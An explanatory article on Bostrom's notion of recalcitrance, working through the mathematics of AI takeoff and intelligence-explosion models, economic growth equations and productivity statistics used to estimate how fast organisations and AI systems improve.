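# Recalcitrance: how hard it is to turn effort into greater intelligence in organisations, societies and AI

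## What does recalcitrance mean?

Recalcitrance measures how hard a system is to improve. It is the effort put into improving the system divided by the resulting rate of improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this sense in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the prospect of machines far more capable than people. The concept applies to anything that solves intellectual problems, including a brain, a firm, a country, humanity as a whole or a computer program. Bostrom judged the recalcitrance of organisations to be high and expected that of artificial intelligence (AI) to be low once it comes near human level. This contrast is part of his argument that a machine that matches one person would probably soon surpass everyone.

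### From human level to superintelligence

Bostrom opens Chapter 4 of the book (pages 62 to 77) by asking how long it will take, if someone builds a machine with roughly human general intelligence, before a machine becomes radically superintelligent. By a superintelligence he means an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains. This question is separate from when the first human-level machine will arrive. Someone can believe that it is a century away, or have no opinion, and still hold that progress from there to superintelligence will be quick.

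He uses two horizontal lines on a graph of machine capability over time to define where the climb begins and ends (page 63). The lower line, the human baseline, is what a representative adult can do with the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. The upper line, the civilisation baseline, is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. He fixes both at their levels at the time of writing, so they don't rise if people become more capable. The takeoff begins when a machine reaches the human baseline and ends when it reaches what he calls strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the civilisation baseline.

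During the takeoff, the machine may pass the crossover, the point after which its further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from outside researchers. Bostrom says in an endnote that the crossover may be gradual, with the machine overtaking the outside team on one design task after another. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, uses an imaginary case at Google to show how far an ordinary company is from the crossover. Suppose Google makes searching 10% faster. If its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next round of improvements comes 1.0005 times as fast. Google's products would have to organise almost everything its employees do for a 10% improvement in those products to make the employees nearly 10% more productive.

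Bostrom sorts takeoffs by their length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He based the categories on what people would have time to do. During a slow takeoff, governments could train experts, try out policies and negotiate treaties. During a moderate one, they could only adapt existing laws and security systems, and during a fast one, only earlier preparations would help. He grants on page 65 that nothing outside myth and religion resembles a fast or moderate takeoff, but still argues that a slow one is improbable. Forecasters still use his categories. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, restates them and also describes a rival "persistent bottleneck" position, which holds that a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research and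 development from superintelligence.

### Optimisation power divided by recalcitrance

How fast a system becomes more intelligent depends, on Bostrom's account, on how much work goes into making it so and on how readily the system responds. The work he calls optimisation power. He defines it as quality-weighted design effort, so the skill of the designers counts as well as their hours. Recalcitrance is the inverse of responsiveness. On page 65 he puts the two together:

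**Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

We can work out a system's recalcitrance from how much design effort goes into it and how fast it improves as a result. Suppose two firms each raise their output per worker by 2% a year, one with ten engineers and the other with a thousand equally good ones. The second firm is a hundred times as recalcitrant as the first. Slow progress alone is therefore poor evidence of recalcitrance, because a system may improve slowly when hardly anyone is working on it. Bostrom suspects this is partly why progress has been slow on drugs that enhance healthy minds, a field that medicine has neglected.

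*Superintelligence 6* calls the equation "true by definition", which is fair, because if recalcitrance is defined as effort divided by improvement, no observation could contradict it. The disagreement about takeoff speeds is over testable claims about how the equation's terms behave, such as the claim that the recalcitrance of AI will fall or hold steady around human level.

Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify intelligence, design effort and recalcitrance. Benthall (2017), who criticises the book's argument in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, also notes that the model lacks units, but finds it useful for spelling out intuitions. Units matter because the choice of scale can change the conclusion. If a program's score doubles every year under constant effort, its recalcitrance falls each year when progress is measured in points but stays constant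 when progress is measured in doublings. Comparing a government department with a language model is harder still because they share no obvious scale.

Benthall's way round this is to examine a single task. He picks prediction, on which he thinks much other intelligent work depends, and models it as Bayesian inference, the revision of beliefs in the light of data according to the rules of probability. A predictor can improve in four respects:

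- It can calculate its revisions more accurately, up to the point where they are perfect.
- It can calculate them faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way of choosing these before it sees any data.
- It can gather better data, which has no upper bound, and here the difficulty depends on the system's surroundings.

Benthall concludes that a system cannot get far by rewriting its own algorithms and would mainly need faster hardware and better data. His argument does not fully support this conclusion. Recalcitrance does become infinite at a ceiling, but the takeoff question is about the stretch between human level and superintelligence, and he does not estimate how far below the ceiling that stretch lies.

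Recalcitrance also changes as a system improves. People tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort. However, some improvements make later ones easier. Bostrom illustrates these changes with a jigsaw puzzle (page 66). The corners and edges go in quickly, the next pieces are slow to place, and the work speeds up again towards the end because so few gaps remain. Benthall is mistaken in writing that Bostrom never mentions the possibility of recalcitrance rising with intelligence. Apart from the jigsaw, Bostrom describes such a rise for software copies of human brains (page 69) and argues that a fast takeoff could happen even with moderately increasing recalcitrance if optimisation power grew quickly enough (page 73).

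### How Bostrom ranks the paths

Bostrom then considers how recalcitrant each known path to greater intelligence would be. He grades the paths in words instead of numbers, and for several he describes a curve because he expects the difficulty to change as work proceeds. Whole brain emulation, in the table below, means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it as software.

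| Path | Recalcitrance, as Bostrom judges it | His reason | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet, public health and education | Rising, steeply so for diet and health | Most countries have already dealt with the worst deficiencies, and fewer talented people now lack good schooling | 66 |
| Drugs that enhance thinking | May fall before it rises | Basic knowledge is missing, so research could open up some easy gains, which would then run out | 66–67 |
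| Genetic selection | U-shaped | Cheap testing and embryo selection would make gains easier until the best existing gene variants were in use; each generation also needs time to grow up | 67 |
| Brain implants | Very high at first | Close integration with the cortex is difficult; if it became easy, recalcitrance might plummet | 67 |
| Organisations and networks | High | Vast effort brings small yearly gains, and organisations need constant reform just to keep up with changing circumstances | 67 |
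| The Internet | Moderate, likely to rise | Progress is fairly swift but takes much work, and easy gains such as email and search engines run out | 67 |
| Whole brain emulation | Hard to estimate; a plunge after the first success, then perhaps a rise | Once scanning works, further improvement is mostly a matter of software | 68–69 |
| AI | Uncertain for algorithms, possibly very low overall | A human-level system could absorb existing knowledge and run on more hardware | 69–73 |

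Organisations are the only path outside machine intelligence for which the chapter's main text gives a rate of improvement. Bostrom estimates that humanity's total capacity grows by perhaps no more than a couple of percent a year. He calls the effort behind that growth vast but gives no figure for it. Calculating recalcitrance requires both numbers, so his grade of "high" is a judgement. The grade describes the speed of improvement, so it is compatible with large gains over long periods. Earlier in the book he credits language, writing, printing and a growing population with an enormous increase in humanity's collective intelligence, and he thinks that better networks and organisations might eventually amount to a weak form of superintelligence. But he cannot see how they could produce anything faster than a slow takeoff, because organisations run by people must work at a human pace.

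He is less sure about machines than the contrast with organisations suggests. On page 66 he says that recalcitrance "at the critical juncture seems low", but on page 77 he says that its course in that region is not well understood and that he cannot exclude a slow takeoff. He still considers a fast or moderate one more likely, in large part because optimisation power would grow during the takeoff whether or not recalcitrance fell. Before the crossover, a promising machine would attract more researchers, money and computing power. After it, every gain in the machine's ability would add to the effort that goes into the next gain.

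### Yudkowsky's returns on cognitive reinvestment

The nearest earlier idea comes from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out to sharpen a 1965 claim by the statistician I. J. Good. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it would design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky asks about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional ability a mind gets when it uses its ability to acquire more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and whether that is enough to sustain the process.

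He illustrates the question with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces is called *k*, and a reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies away if it is below one. In the Chicago pile *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It doubled this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. In the analogy with AI, a *k* below one means that improvements peter out, a *k* slightly above one means growth like that of the world economy, and a *k* far above one, with gains that feed back quickly, means an intelligence explosion.

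Recalcitrance applies to any system that someone is trying to improve, even one that contributes nothing to the work, such as a chess program that its programmers adjust. Returns on reinvestment exist only where a system's gains feed back into its own improvement. A single value of *k* therefore combines the effort an improved system can supply with the resistance that effort meets, which Bostrom treats separately. The two writers also use "optimisation power" differently. For Yudkowsky it is the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference (page 8 of his report). Deep Blue, the computer that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had a great deal of this ability on a chessboard, but it exerted no optimisation power in Bostrom's sense because it did no design work on itself or any other system.

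Yudkowsky comes closer to recalcitrance when he discusses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every 18 months. He interprets the trend as the speed at which engineers of constant ability have moved along an underlying "difficulty curve", and he expects that faster engineers would move along it faster. He considers the objection that anyone can count transistors but nobody has measured "difficulty", so a careful forecaster should extend the observed trend. He replies that minds running a million times as fast as ours would experience the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours, and it is hard to believe that they would still take 18 months to produce their next generation of chips. The same argument supports the concept of recalcitrance, because it gives forecasters a reason to want such a quantity,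 but it doesn't provide a method of measuring it.

To measure recalcitrance, Yudkowsky proposed that each party to the debate write down the curves it assumes between investment and output and check them against history. He did not expect one curve to fit every case. A fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing power to look ahead linearly further, whereas the chipmaker Intel's investment grew exponentially and the computing power it produced doubled even faster.

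Later modellers have split the problem into more parts. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats an entire AI research and development operation as the system. It uses separate terms for the feedback from better AI to research, the delay before that feedback arrives, and "frontier hardness". Frontier hardness is the rate at which direct work on AI becomes less productive as capability advances, with the feedback held fixed. It corresponds to how quickly recalcitrance rises, so a system that is very hard to improve today could still have low frontier hardness if the next steps were no harder than the last.

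## How does recalcitrance shape the speed of improvement?

Low recalcitrance makes any improvement quicker, but the course of progress over many years depends more on how recalcitrance changes as the system gets better. To see why, write I for a system's intelligence, O for the optimisation power applied to it and R for its recalcitrance. Bostrom's equation becomes

**dI/dt = O/R**

where dI/dt is the rate at which intelligence rises with time, t.

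We can also rearrange the equation to find how long it takes to get from one level of intelligence to another. A small gain in intelligence, dI, takes a time of (R/O) × dI, so the total time is the sum of these small times, which is the integral of R/O between the two levels. If recalcitrance is ten times as high over part of the range, that part takes ten times as long for the same effort. The length of a takeoff therefore depends on recalcitrance over the whole range from human level to superintelligence, and we can infer little about it from low recalcitrance at the start.

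### Systems that improve themselves

Suppose a fixed team applies constant effort, c, to a system with constant recalcitrance, k. The system's intelligence then grows linearly, by c/k every year. If ten programmers add 5 points a year to a chess program's score, they will add 50 points in ten years, and twenty equally good programmers would add 100. Progress doesn't speed up, because a better chess program doesn't help the programmers improve it.

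Now let the system do the work. On page 76 Bostrom assumes that a machine applies all its intelligence to improving itself and that nobody else contributes, so O = I. If R is still the constant k, then

**dI/dt = I/k, with the solution I = I₀ e^(t/k)**

where I₀ is the starting level. Intelligence now grows exponentially and doubles every k ln 2, or about 0.69k. Whether this is fast depends on k. Bostrom thinks that the doubling time could be mere seconds if growth happened at electronic speeds (page 74). But something that grows by 2% a year is also growing exponentially, with a k of about 50 years and a doubling time of about 35.

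Bostrom calls constant recalcitrance "a rather special case". A more general assumption is that recalcitrance is proportional to some power of intelligence, R = kI^p. Each doubling of intelligence then multiplies recalcitrance by 2^p, so recalcitrance rises if p is positive and falls if p is negative. With O = I as before,

**dI/dt = I^(1−p)/k**

To solve this, put everything that contains I on one side, which gives I^(p−1) dI = dt/k, and integrate. If we take the starting level as 1, the result for any p other than zero is

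**I^p = 1 + pt/k**

When p is positive, 1 + pt/k grows steadily and intelligence follows a power law, I = (1 + pt/k)^(1/p). Intelligence eventually rises as the square of time if p is ½, and in a straight line if p is 1. When p is negative, 1 + pt/k shrinks and reaches zero at time k/|p|. Because I is now a negative power of 1 + pt/k, intelligence goes to infinity at that time. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

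The table below shows six such systems with k set at 10 years. Each doubling takes 2^p times as long as the one before.

| p | Effect of each doubling of intelligence on recalcitrance | Long-run growth | Length of the first three doublings, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Halves it | Infinite after 10 years | 5, 2.5, 1.25 |
| −½ | Cuts it by 29% | Infinite after 20 years | 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 |
| 0 | None | Exponential | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 |
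| ½ | Raises it by 41% | As the square of time | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6 |
| 1 | Doubles it | Linear | 10, 20, 40 |
| 2 | Quadruples it | As the square root of time | 15, 60, 240 |

All six systems start with the same intelligence, the same recalcitrance and the same growth rate of 10% a year, yet the third doubling takes 15 months in one case and 240 years in another. A forecast therefore needs an estimate of p as well as of today's recalcitrance.

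*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI that helps to build better AI, highlights a case that power laws don't cover, in which growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at any date. In the notation used here, this happens if recalcitrance falls only as 1/log I. The equation is then dI/dt = I log I, and intelligence grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent is itself growing exponentially. A system reaches infinity at a definite date if and only if the total of R/O over every level of intelligence, from the start to infinity, is finite. For R = 1/log I the total is infinite, but raising the logarithm to any power above 1 would make it finite.

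### Bostrom's eighteen-month explosion

Bostrom works through an example in Box 4 of the book (pages 75 to 77). He divides the effort that goes into a machine among the machine itself, the project that is building it and the rest of the world:

**O = O_system + O_project + O_world**

At first the machine contributes very little to its own improvement. A single project usually has only a small fraction of the world's relevant talent, although the Manhattan Project, which brought a large share of the best physicists to Los Alamos, was an exception. A project with a small share of the talent may still supply more of the effort than the rest of the world, because most of the world's talent is working on something else.

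For the example, he holds the total outside effort at a constant, c, and supposes that it doubles the machine's capacity every 18 months. If constant effort produces exponential growth, recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to intelligence, so R = 1/I and

**dI/dt = c ÷ (1/I) = cI**

Bostrom bases the 18-month figure on the historical pace of Moore's law and advances in software. He concedes in an endnote (page 274) that chipmakers' investment and workforce grew over the period, so hardware alone did not improve that quickly for a given amount of effort, but he thinks the figure is more plausible once software is included.

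The crossover comes when the machine's own contribution, I, equals the outside effort, c. The total effort is then twice what it was, and from this point

**dI/dt = (c + I)I**

Let x be the machine's contribution as a multiple of the outside effort, so that x = 1 at the crossover. Separating the variables and integrating gives

**x/(1 + x) = ½ × 2^(t/18)**

with t in months after the crossover. The left-hand side gets close to 1 only as x becomes enormous, and the right-hand side reaches 1 at exactly 18 months, so growth diverges there. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, the next 4.7 and the one after that 2.7. Bostrom writes that capacity has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months. The exact figure is 17.97, and the difference is a good illustration of how late the growth comes. At 17.9 months capacity has grown only about 260-fold, and it nearly quadruples in the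 two days or so that remain.

Bostrom's calculation in the box assumes that recalcitrance halves with every doubling of intelligence, but he then mistakenly refers to "the assumption that recalcitrance is constant", which he says would fail as the machine approached physical limits. The explosion depends both on recalcitrance falling and on the machine contributing to the work. Together, they produce a thousandfold gain in a year and a half. If recalcitrance stayed at its crossover level, the next doubling would take 10.5 months, later ones would lengthen towards 18 months, and a thousandfold gain would take more than 13 years. If recalcitrance kept falling but the machine contributed nothing, capacity would keep doubling every 18 months and a thousandfold gain would take 15 years.

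Bostrom also simplifies by ignoring the machine's contribution until the crossover and then counting all of it. If the machine had contributed in proportion to its intelligence all along, the doubling just before the crossover would have taken 10.5 months instead of 18. He offers the example only as an illustration. It shows how feedback works but gives no reason to expect recalcitrance to fall as 1/I.

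### Ceilings and delays

Few people who use such models expect anything to become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats a singularity as a date before which some factor missing from the model must become dominant. One such factor is a ceiling on intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and a machine might stop improving well before perfection because it had reached the limits of its type of hardware or lacked training data for some skills. Recalcitrance would rise steeply near any such ceiling, but if the ceiling were far above human level, the model could still describe most of the growth below it correctly.

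Delay also limits the speed of improvement, though less obviously. In the equation dI/dt = O/R, effort responds to intelligence at once, but it takes time to design, build and train an improved machine before it can contribute to the next round. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so a singularity is impossible however large the gains are. For example, a machine that obeyed dI/dt = I² would reach infinite intelligence at a definite date, but one that added I² to its intelligence once a year would grow only as a double exponential.

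A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total time to be finite. In a 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the chips they design. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, for a total of four years. If the rounds instead took a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total would grow without limit and there would be no singularity.

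According to the paper, generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the present method of printing circuits on chips might take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. Rewriting the software that surrounds a trained model may take only seconds, but doing this repeatedly without changing the model would soon yield little. If generation times shrink to a minimum while each generation still improves the machine by the same percentage, growth speeds up and then settles into a faster exponential, which lasts until the machine nears a ceiling. In Bostrom's terms, if the machine supplies all the effort, recalcitrance falls while generations are getting shorter and stays constant once they reach the minimum.

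### Rising recalcitrance

Benthall examines what happens if recalcitrance rises along with intelligence. He lets the effort be aI + b, where aI comes from the system and b from outsiders, and adds a recalcitrance of mI + n, with all four constants positive:

**dI/dt = (aI + b)/(mI + n)**

Once I is large, b and n hardly matter and the rate settles at a/m. Growth is then linear, as in the p = 1 case in the table, because any extra effort from a more intelligent system goes into overcoming extra resistance. Benthall says the rate approaches a/m from below, but this is true only if b/n is smaller than a/m. If b/n is larger, because outside help is strong and initial recalcitrance is low, the system would improve quickly at first and then slow down.

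He concludes that there would be no intelligence explosion in these circumstances. This is right if "explosion" means accelerating growth, but linear growth can still be fast. A machine that gained the equivalent of one ordinary adult's ability every hour would have a thousand times that ability within six weeks. Benthall expects recalcitrance to rise because easy improvements run out, but he does not claim that it must rise in proportion to intelligence. If it rose only as the square root of intelligence, growth would keep accelerating, although each doubling would take longer than the last.

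Bostrom, by contrast, thinks that a fast takeoff could happen despite a moderate rise in recalcitrance if optimisation power grew quickly enough. He does not say how quickly, but the equation shows what his claim requires. Let effort be proportional to I^q and recalcitrance to I^p, so that dI/dt is proportional to I^(q−p). Growth is exponential if q exceeds p by exactly 1, and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time if q exceeds p by more than 1. A machine that relies entirely on its own intelligence has q = 1, so if p is above 0, each doubling takes longer than the last. To offset this, effort must grow faster than intelligence, for example because investors pay for more computers and researchers as the machine becomes more useful.

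Outside effort may also grow at a steady rate g, whatever the machine can do. Intelligence then eventually grows at the rate g/(1 + p). If p = 1 and effort doubles every year, intelligence doubles every two years. Intelligence can therefore grow exponentially while recalcitrance steadily rises, but in this case only as long as effort keeps growing.

### The choice of scale

All these results depend on how we measure intelligence. Take the machine that supplies its own effort and has constant recalcitrance, so that O = I and R = k. One observer records I and sees it grow exponentially. Another records J = log I and sees it rise by the same amount, 1/k, every year. Both agree that the effort is growing exponentially. The second observer, who sees more and more effort produce the same yearly gain, calculates

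**O ÷ dJ/dt = I ÷ (1/k) = kI**

and reports that recalcitrance doubles whenever the machine's intelligence, as measured by I, doubles. The history is identical, but recalcitrance is constant on one scale and rising on the other.

Whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially depends on how their strength is measured. Elo ratings are logarithms of an underlying measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that researchers often describe the progress of chess programs as linear because their Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but that the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

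The choice of scale may also explain Bostrom's slip in calling recalcitrance constant. He wrote the equations in his Box 4 for I itself, but in them log I rises at the rate c + I, which equals the effort. Recalcitrance is therefore constant if we measure progress in doublings, and he may have had that measure in mind.

Some conclusions stay the same when we change from I to log I. If I goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm, and the singularity in Box 4 comes at 18 months on either scale. But with other pairs of measures, one can become infinite while the other stays finite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of the average time a machine works before it makes a mistake. This could become infinite on a certain date, when the percentage of tasks the machine gets right would only reach 100. The machine would then be perfectly reliable at those tasks,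 perhaps without being able to do anything harder.

### The economists' version

Economists usually avoid some of the difficulty by measuring proportional improvement. Bostrom mentions in an endnote that a few people had tried to model an intelligence explosion with the theory of economic growth. He thought that the theory was too poorly developed to give authoritative forecasts, although it might supply useful concepts. Many later models of AI progress nevertheless start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity:

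**(dA/dt)/A = θ L^λ A^(−β)**

Here A is productivity or efficiency, such as how much useful work a computer program gets out of a given machine, and the left-hand side is A's proportional growth rate. L is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1, the speed less than doubles because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become to find as A rises. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate from a given effort by 2^(−β).

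Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting this equation to data. The quantity that matters most in such models is **r = λ/β**, the returns to research effort. To see what it means, suppose that A and L both grow exponentially, at rates g_A and g_L. The left-hand side of the equation is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. L^λ grows at the rate λg_L and A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg_A, and these cancel only if λg_L = βg_A. Hence

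**r = λ/β = g_A/g_L**

In other words, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If effort doubles every 10 years and efficiency every 20, r is 0.5. When effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort eventually doubles at the same pace, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

So far the effort has come from outside. Suppose instead that AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, C, and that A is the efficiency with which they use it. Doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research, so L = CA. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes this substitution, which gives

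**(dA/dt)/A = θ C^λ A^(λ−β)**

If λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1, the growth rate rises with A. With r = 2, for example, one doubling of effort eventually produces two doublings of efficiency, which supply two more doublings of effort. If r is exactly 1, the extra research just offsets the extra difficulty, so growth is exponential. If r is below 1, efficiency keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last.

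We can translate this into Bostrom's terms by treating L as optimisation power and A as intelligence. Recalcitrance is then L divided by dA/dt:

**R = L^(1−λ) A^(β−1)/θ**

When L = CA, this is proportional to A^(β−λ), so β − λ is the p of the earlier table. Recalcitrance falls as the system improves if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and rises if r is below 1. Whether growth accelerates depends only on r, but its pace also depends on λ. If λ is 1 and β is ½, r is 2 and each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. If λ is ½ and β is ¼, r is still 2 but each doubling takes 84% as long.

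In proportional terms, recalcitrance is L^(1−λ) A^β/θ, which for a given effort rises with A whenever β is positive. Its reciprocal is research productivity, the proportional improvement per unit of research effort. When β is positive but smaller than λ, research productivity falls year after year even as growth accelerates. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore does not by itself show that a self-improving system would slow down, because the system might be adding research effort faster than the difficulty increases.

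Before the crossover, Box 4 corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, so proportional improvements never get harder to find and r is infinite. Erdil and colleagues identify the same values with economist Paul Romer's well-known 1990 growth model. A positive β would slow Bostrom's explosion, and a β above 1 would prevent it if λ stayed at 1.

The cutoff of 1 depends on effort rising in proportion to A. If we measured the square of efficiency instead, r and the cutoff would both double, but the actual progress would be the same. To choose a scale, Erdil and colleagues suggest asking whether exponential growth in effort would eventually make the measure grow exponentially. If the measure would rise only linearly, as Elo ratings might, researchers should convert it to an exponential scale before using the equation.

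The cutoff also changes if improvement raises effort by more than one route. In an example from Erdil and colleagues, A is the productivity of an economy that invests part of its output in equipment, which also serves as the input to research. If doubling the equipment multiplies output by 2^α, growth reaches infinity at a definite date when r + α is greater than 1. With an α of 0.3, for instance, r would have to exceed only 0.7, because even before productivity improves, extra equipment raises output, and part of that output is invested in more equipment.

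Small errors in r can therefore reverse a forecast, and r is hard to measure. The simplest method divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort, but Erdil and colleagues warn that in realistic cases the result can differ from more rigorous estimates by a factor of three or more. For Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records, they put r at 0.825, though the data could not rule out a value of 1 or higher. A value below 1 would mean that a Stockfish able to do its own programmers' work would improve more and more slowly.

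## Where does the estimate of a couple of percent a year come from?

On page 67 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that humanity's total capacity grows by "perhaps no more than a couple of percent" a year. His only support is an endnote on page 273, where he says that average global economic productivity grew by 4.3% a year from 1960 to 2000. He adds that only part of this growth came from gains in organisational efficiency, although some networks and processes improve much faster. He doesn't explain how he got from 4.3% to a couple of percent.

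### What grew by 4.3%

*Productivity and aggregate growth* (Isaksson 2007), a working paper of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, compared 112 countries over those forty years. The paper's 4.3% (page 15) is the growth of world output, the total quantity of goods and services these countries produced. Bostrom's endnote mislabels it as productivity growth.

A calculation on page 2 of Bostrom's own book supports the same conclusion. He works out how rich the world will be in 2050 and 2100 if its economy keeps growing at the pace of the previous fifty years, and his answers imply economic growth of about 4% a year. In Isaksson's data the workforce grew by 1.67% a year, which leaves about 2.6% a year for growth in output per worker.

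Economists use three growth rates that are easy to confuse. Suppose that in one year a country's output rises by 4%, its workforce by 1.5%, and its capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) by 6%.

- Output has grown by 4%.
- Labour productivity, here output per worker, has grown by about 2.5%, because 1.5% more workers produced the output.
- Total factor productivity (TFP) has grown by 1%. This is the growth that remains after we subtract the contributions of the extra workers and the extra capital.

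To estimate these contributions, economists multiply the growth of each input by its share of national income, typically about a third for capital and two thirds for labour. The extra capital therefore accounts for 6 × ⅓ = 2 percentage points of growth and the extra workers for 1.5 × ⅔ = 1 point, which leaves 1 point for TFP.

The world of 1960 to 2000 looked much like this imaginary country. The world's capital grew by 6.31% a year, so the same method gives TFP growth of about 1.1%. Isaksson reports only 0.32% because he used a different method, data envelopment analysis. He plotted each country's output per worker against its capital per worker and joined up the best performers to form a frontier. A country's TFP then rises if the frontier moves outwards or the country moves closer to it. For the world, shifts of the frontier added 0.23 percentage points a year and catching up added 0.09.

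Over forty years, world output grew more than fivefold and output per worker nearly threefold, while TFP as Isaksson measured it rose by about 14%.

### Which measure fits the claim?

Bostrom's estimate is about right for growth in output per worker, whether he reached it by discounting the mislabelled 4.3% or in some other way. He was discussing how hard it is to make organisations more efficient, and he says in another endnote (page 270) that growth in the human population will contribute only a small factor. His argument is therefore about what a given number of people can do with the tools they have, and output per worker comes closest to measuring that. If we take "humanity's total capacity" literally, total output is the natural measure, because more people can get more done, and a couple of percent would be only about half the true rate.

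The estimate also depends on how countries are weighted. Isaksson gives larger economies more weight in his world figures. With every country weighted equally, output per worker grew by about 2% a year.

But a couple of percent a year is probably too high an estimate for organisational improvement alone. In the imaginary country above, extra capital per worker accounts for 1.5 of the 2.5 points of growth in output per worker. The remaining point is TFP, which includes better organisation but also new technology, the movement of workers to more productive firms and errors in the data.

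TFP growth isn't a strict ceiling on what better organisation contributes, because a more productive economy also attracts more investment. Isaksson warns that the usual accounting understates TFP's importance for this reason. We can allow for it by supposing that capital eventually grows as fast as output. If g_Y, g_A and g_L are the growth rates of output, TFP and labour, then

**g_Y = g_A + ⅓g_Y + ⅔g_L, and so g_Y − g_L = 1.5 × g_A**

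Output per worker therefore grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP in the long run, so TFP growth of 1.1% a year would account for about 1.6 percentage points of the 2.6% annual growth in output per worker from 1960 to 2000. Better organisation would account for some unknown part of those 1.6 points.

### Growth rates as values of k

To compare these rates with the earlier models, we can convert them into k, the recalcitrance of a system that puts all its intelligence into improving itself. Growth of 2% a year means a k of 50 years and a doubling time of about 35. At 4.3% a year, k is about 23 years and the doubling time about 16, so humanity looks roughly twice as easy to improve from the endnote as from the main text.

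Humanity puts only a fraction of its capacity, s, into improving itself, so it grows at the rate s/R, and its recalcitrance is s × k. If s is one tenth, for example, a k of 50 years means a recalcitrance of only 5. The k values below therefore describe the speed of improvement, and we would need an estimate of s to convert them into recalcitrance.

The table compares Isaksson's rates with more recent ones. The world figures come from *Total Economy Database Summary Tables & Charts* (2025), which The Conference Board, a business research organisation, compiles from national statistics. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) covers its mostly rich member countries. Further US figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. MUFG's *Productivity Ebbs and Flows with Technology Cycles* (2026), a bank newsletter, charts the bureau's figures over several decades,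 and Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, reports those for TFP.

| Measure | Place | Period | Growth per year | k, in years | Doubling time, in years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | World | 1960–2000 | 4.3% | 23 | 16 | Isaksson |
| Output | World | 2011–2019 | 3.3% | 30 | 21 | The Conference Board |
| Output | World | 2025 (forecast) | 3.0% | 33 | 23 | The Conference Board |
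| Output per worker | World | 1960–2000 | 2.6% | 38 | 27 | Calculated from Isaksson |
| Output per worker | World | 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 37 | 26 | The Conference Board |
| Output per worker | World | 2011–2019 | 2.2% | 45 | 32 | The Conference Board |
| Output per worker | World | 2025 (forecast) | 2.5% | 40 | 28 | The Conference Board |
| Output per hour | OECD countries | 2010–2019 | 1.3% | 77 | 53 | OECD |
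| Output per hour | OECD countries | 2024 | 1.2% | 83 | 58 | OECD |
| Labour productivity | United States | 1980–2019 | 1.9% | 53 | 36 | MUFG |
| Output per hour | United States | 2024 | 2.2% | 45 | 32 | OECD |
| Output per hour | United States | 2025 (preliminary) | 1.7% | 59 | 41 | OECD |
| TFP | World | 1960–2000 | 0.3% | 313 | 217 | Isaksson |
| TFP | World | 2000–2007 | 0.8% | 125 | 87 | The Conference Board |
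| TFP | World | 2025 (forecast) | 0.6% | 167 | 116 | The Conference Board |
| TFP | United States | 2025 | 0.8% | 125 | 87 | Indeed Hiring Lab |

Bostrom's estimate still fits growth in output per worker well, at a little over 2% a year. Total factor productivity grows much more slowly. The Conference Board estimates that it grew by only 0.1% a year worldwide from 2011 to 2019.

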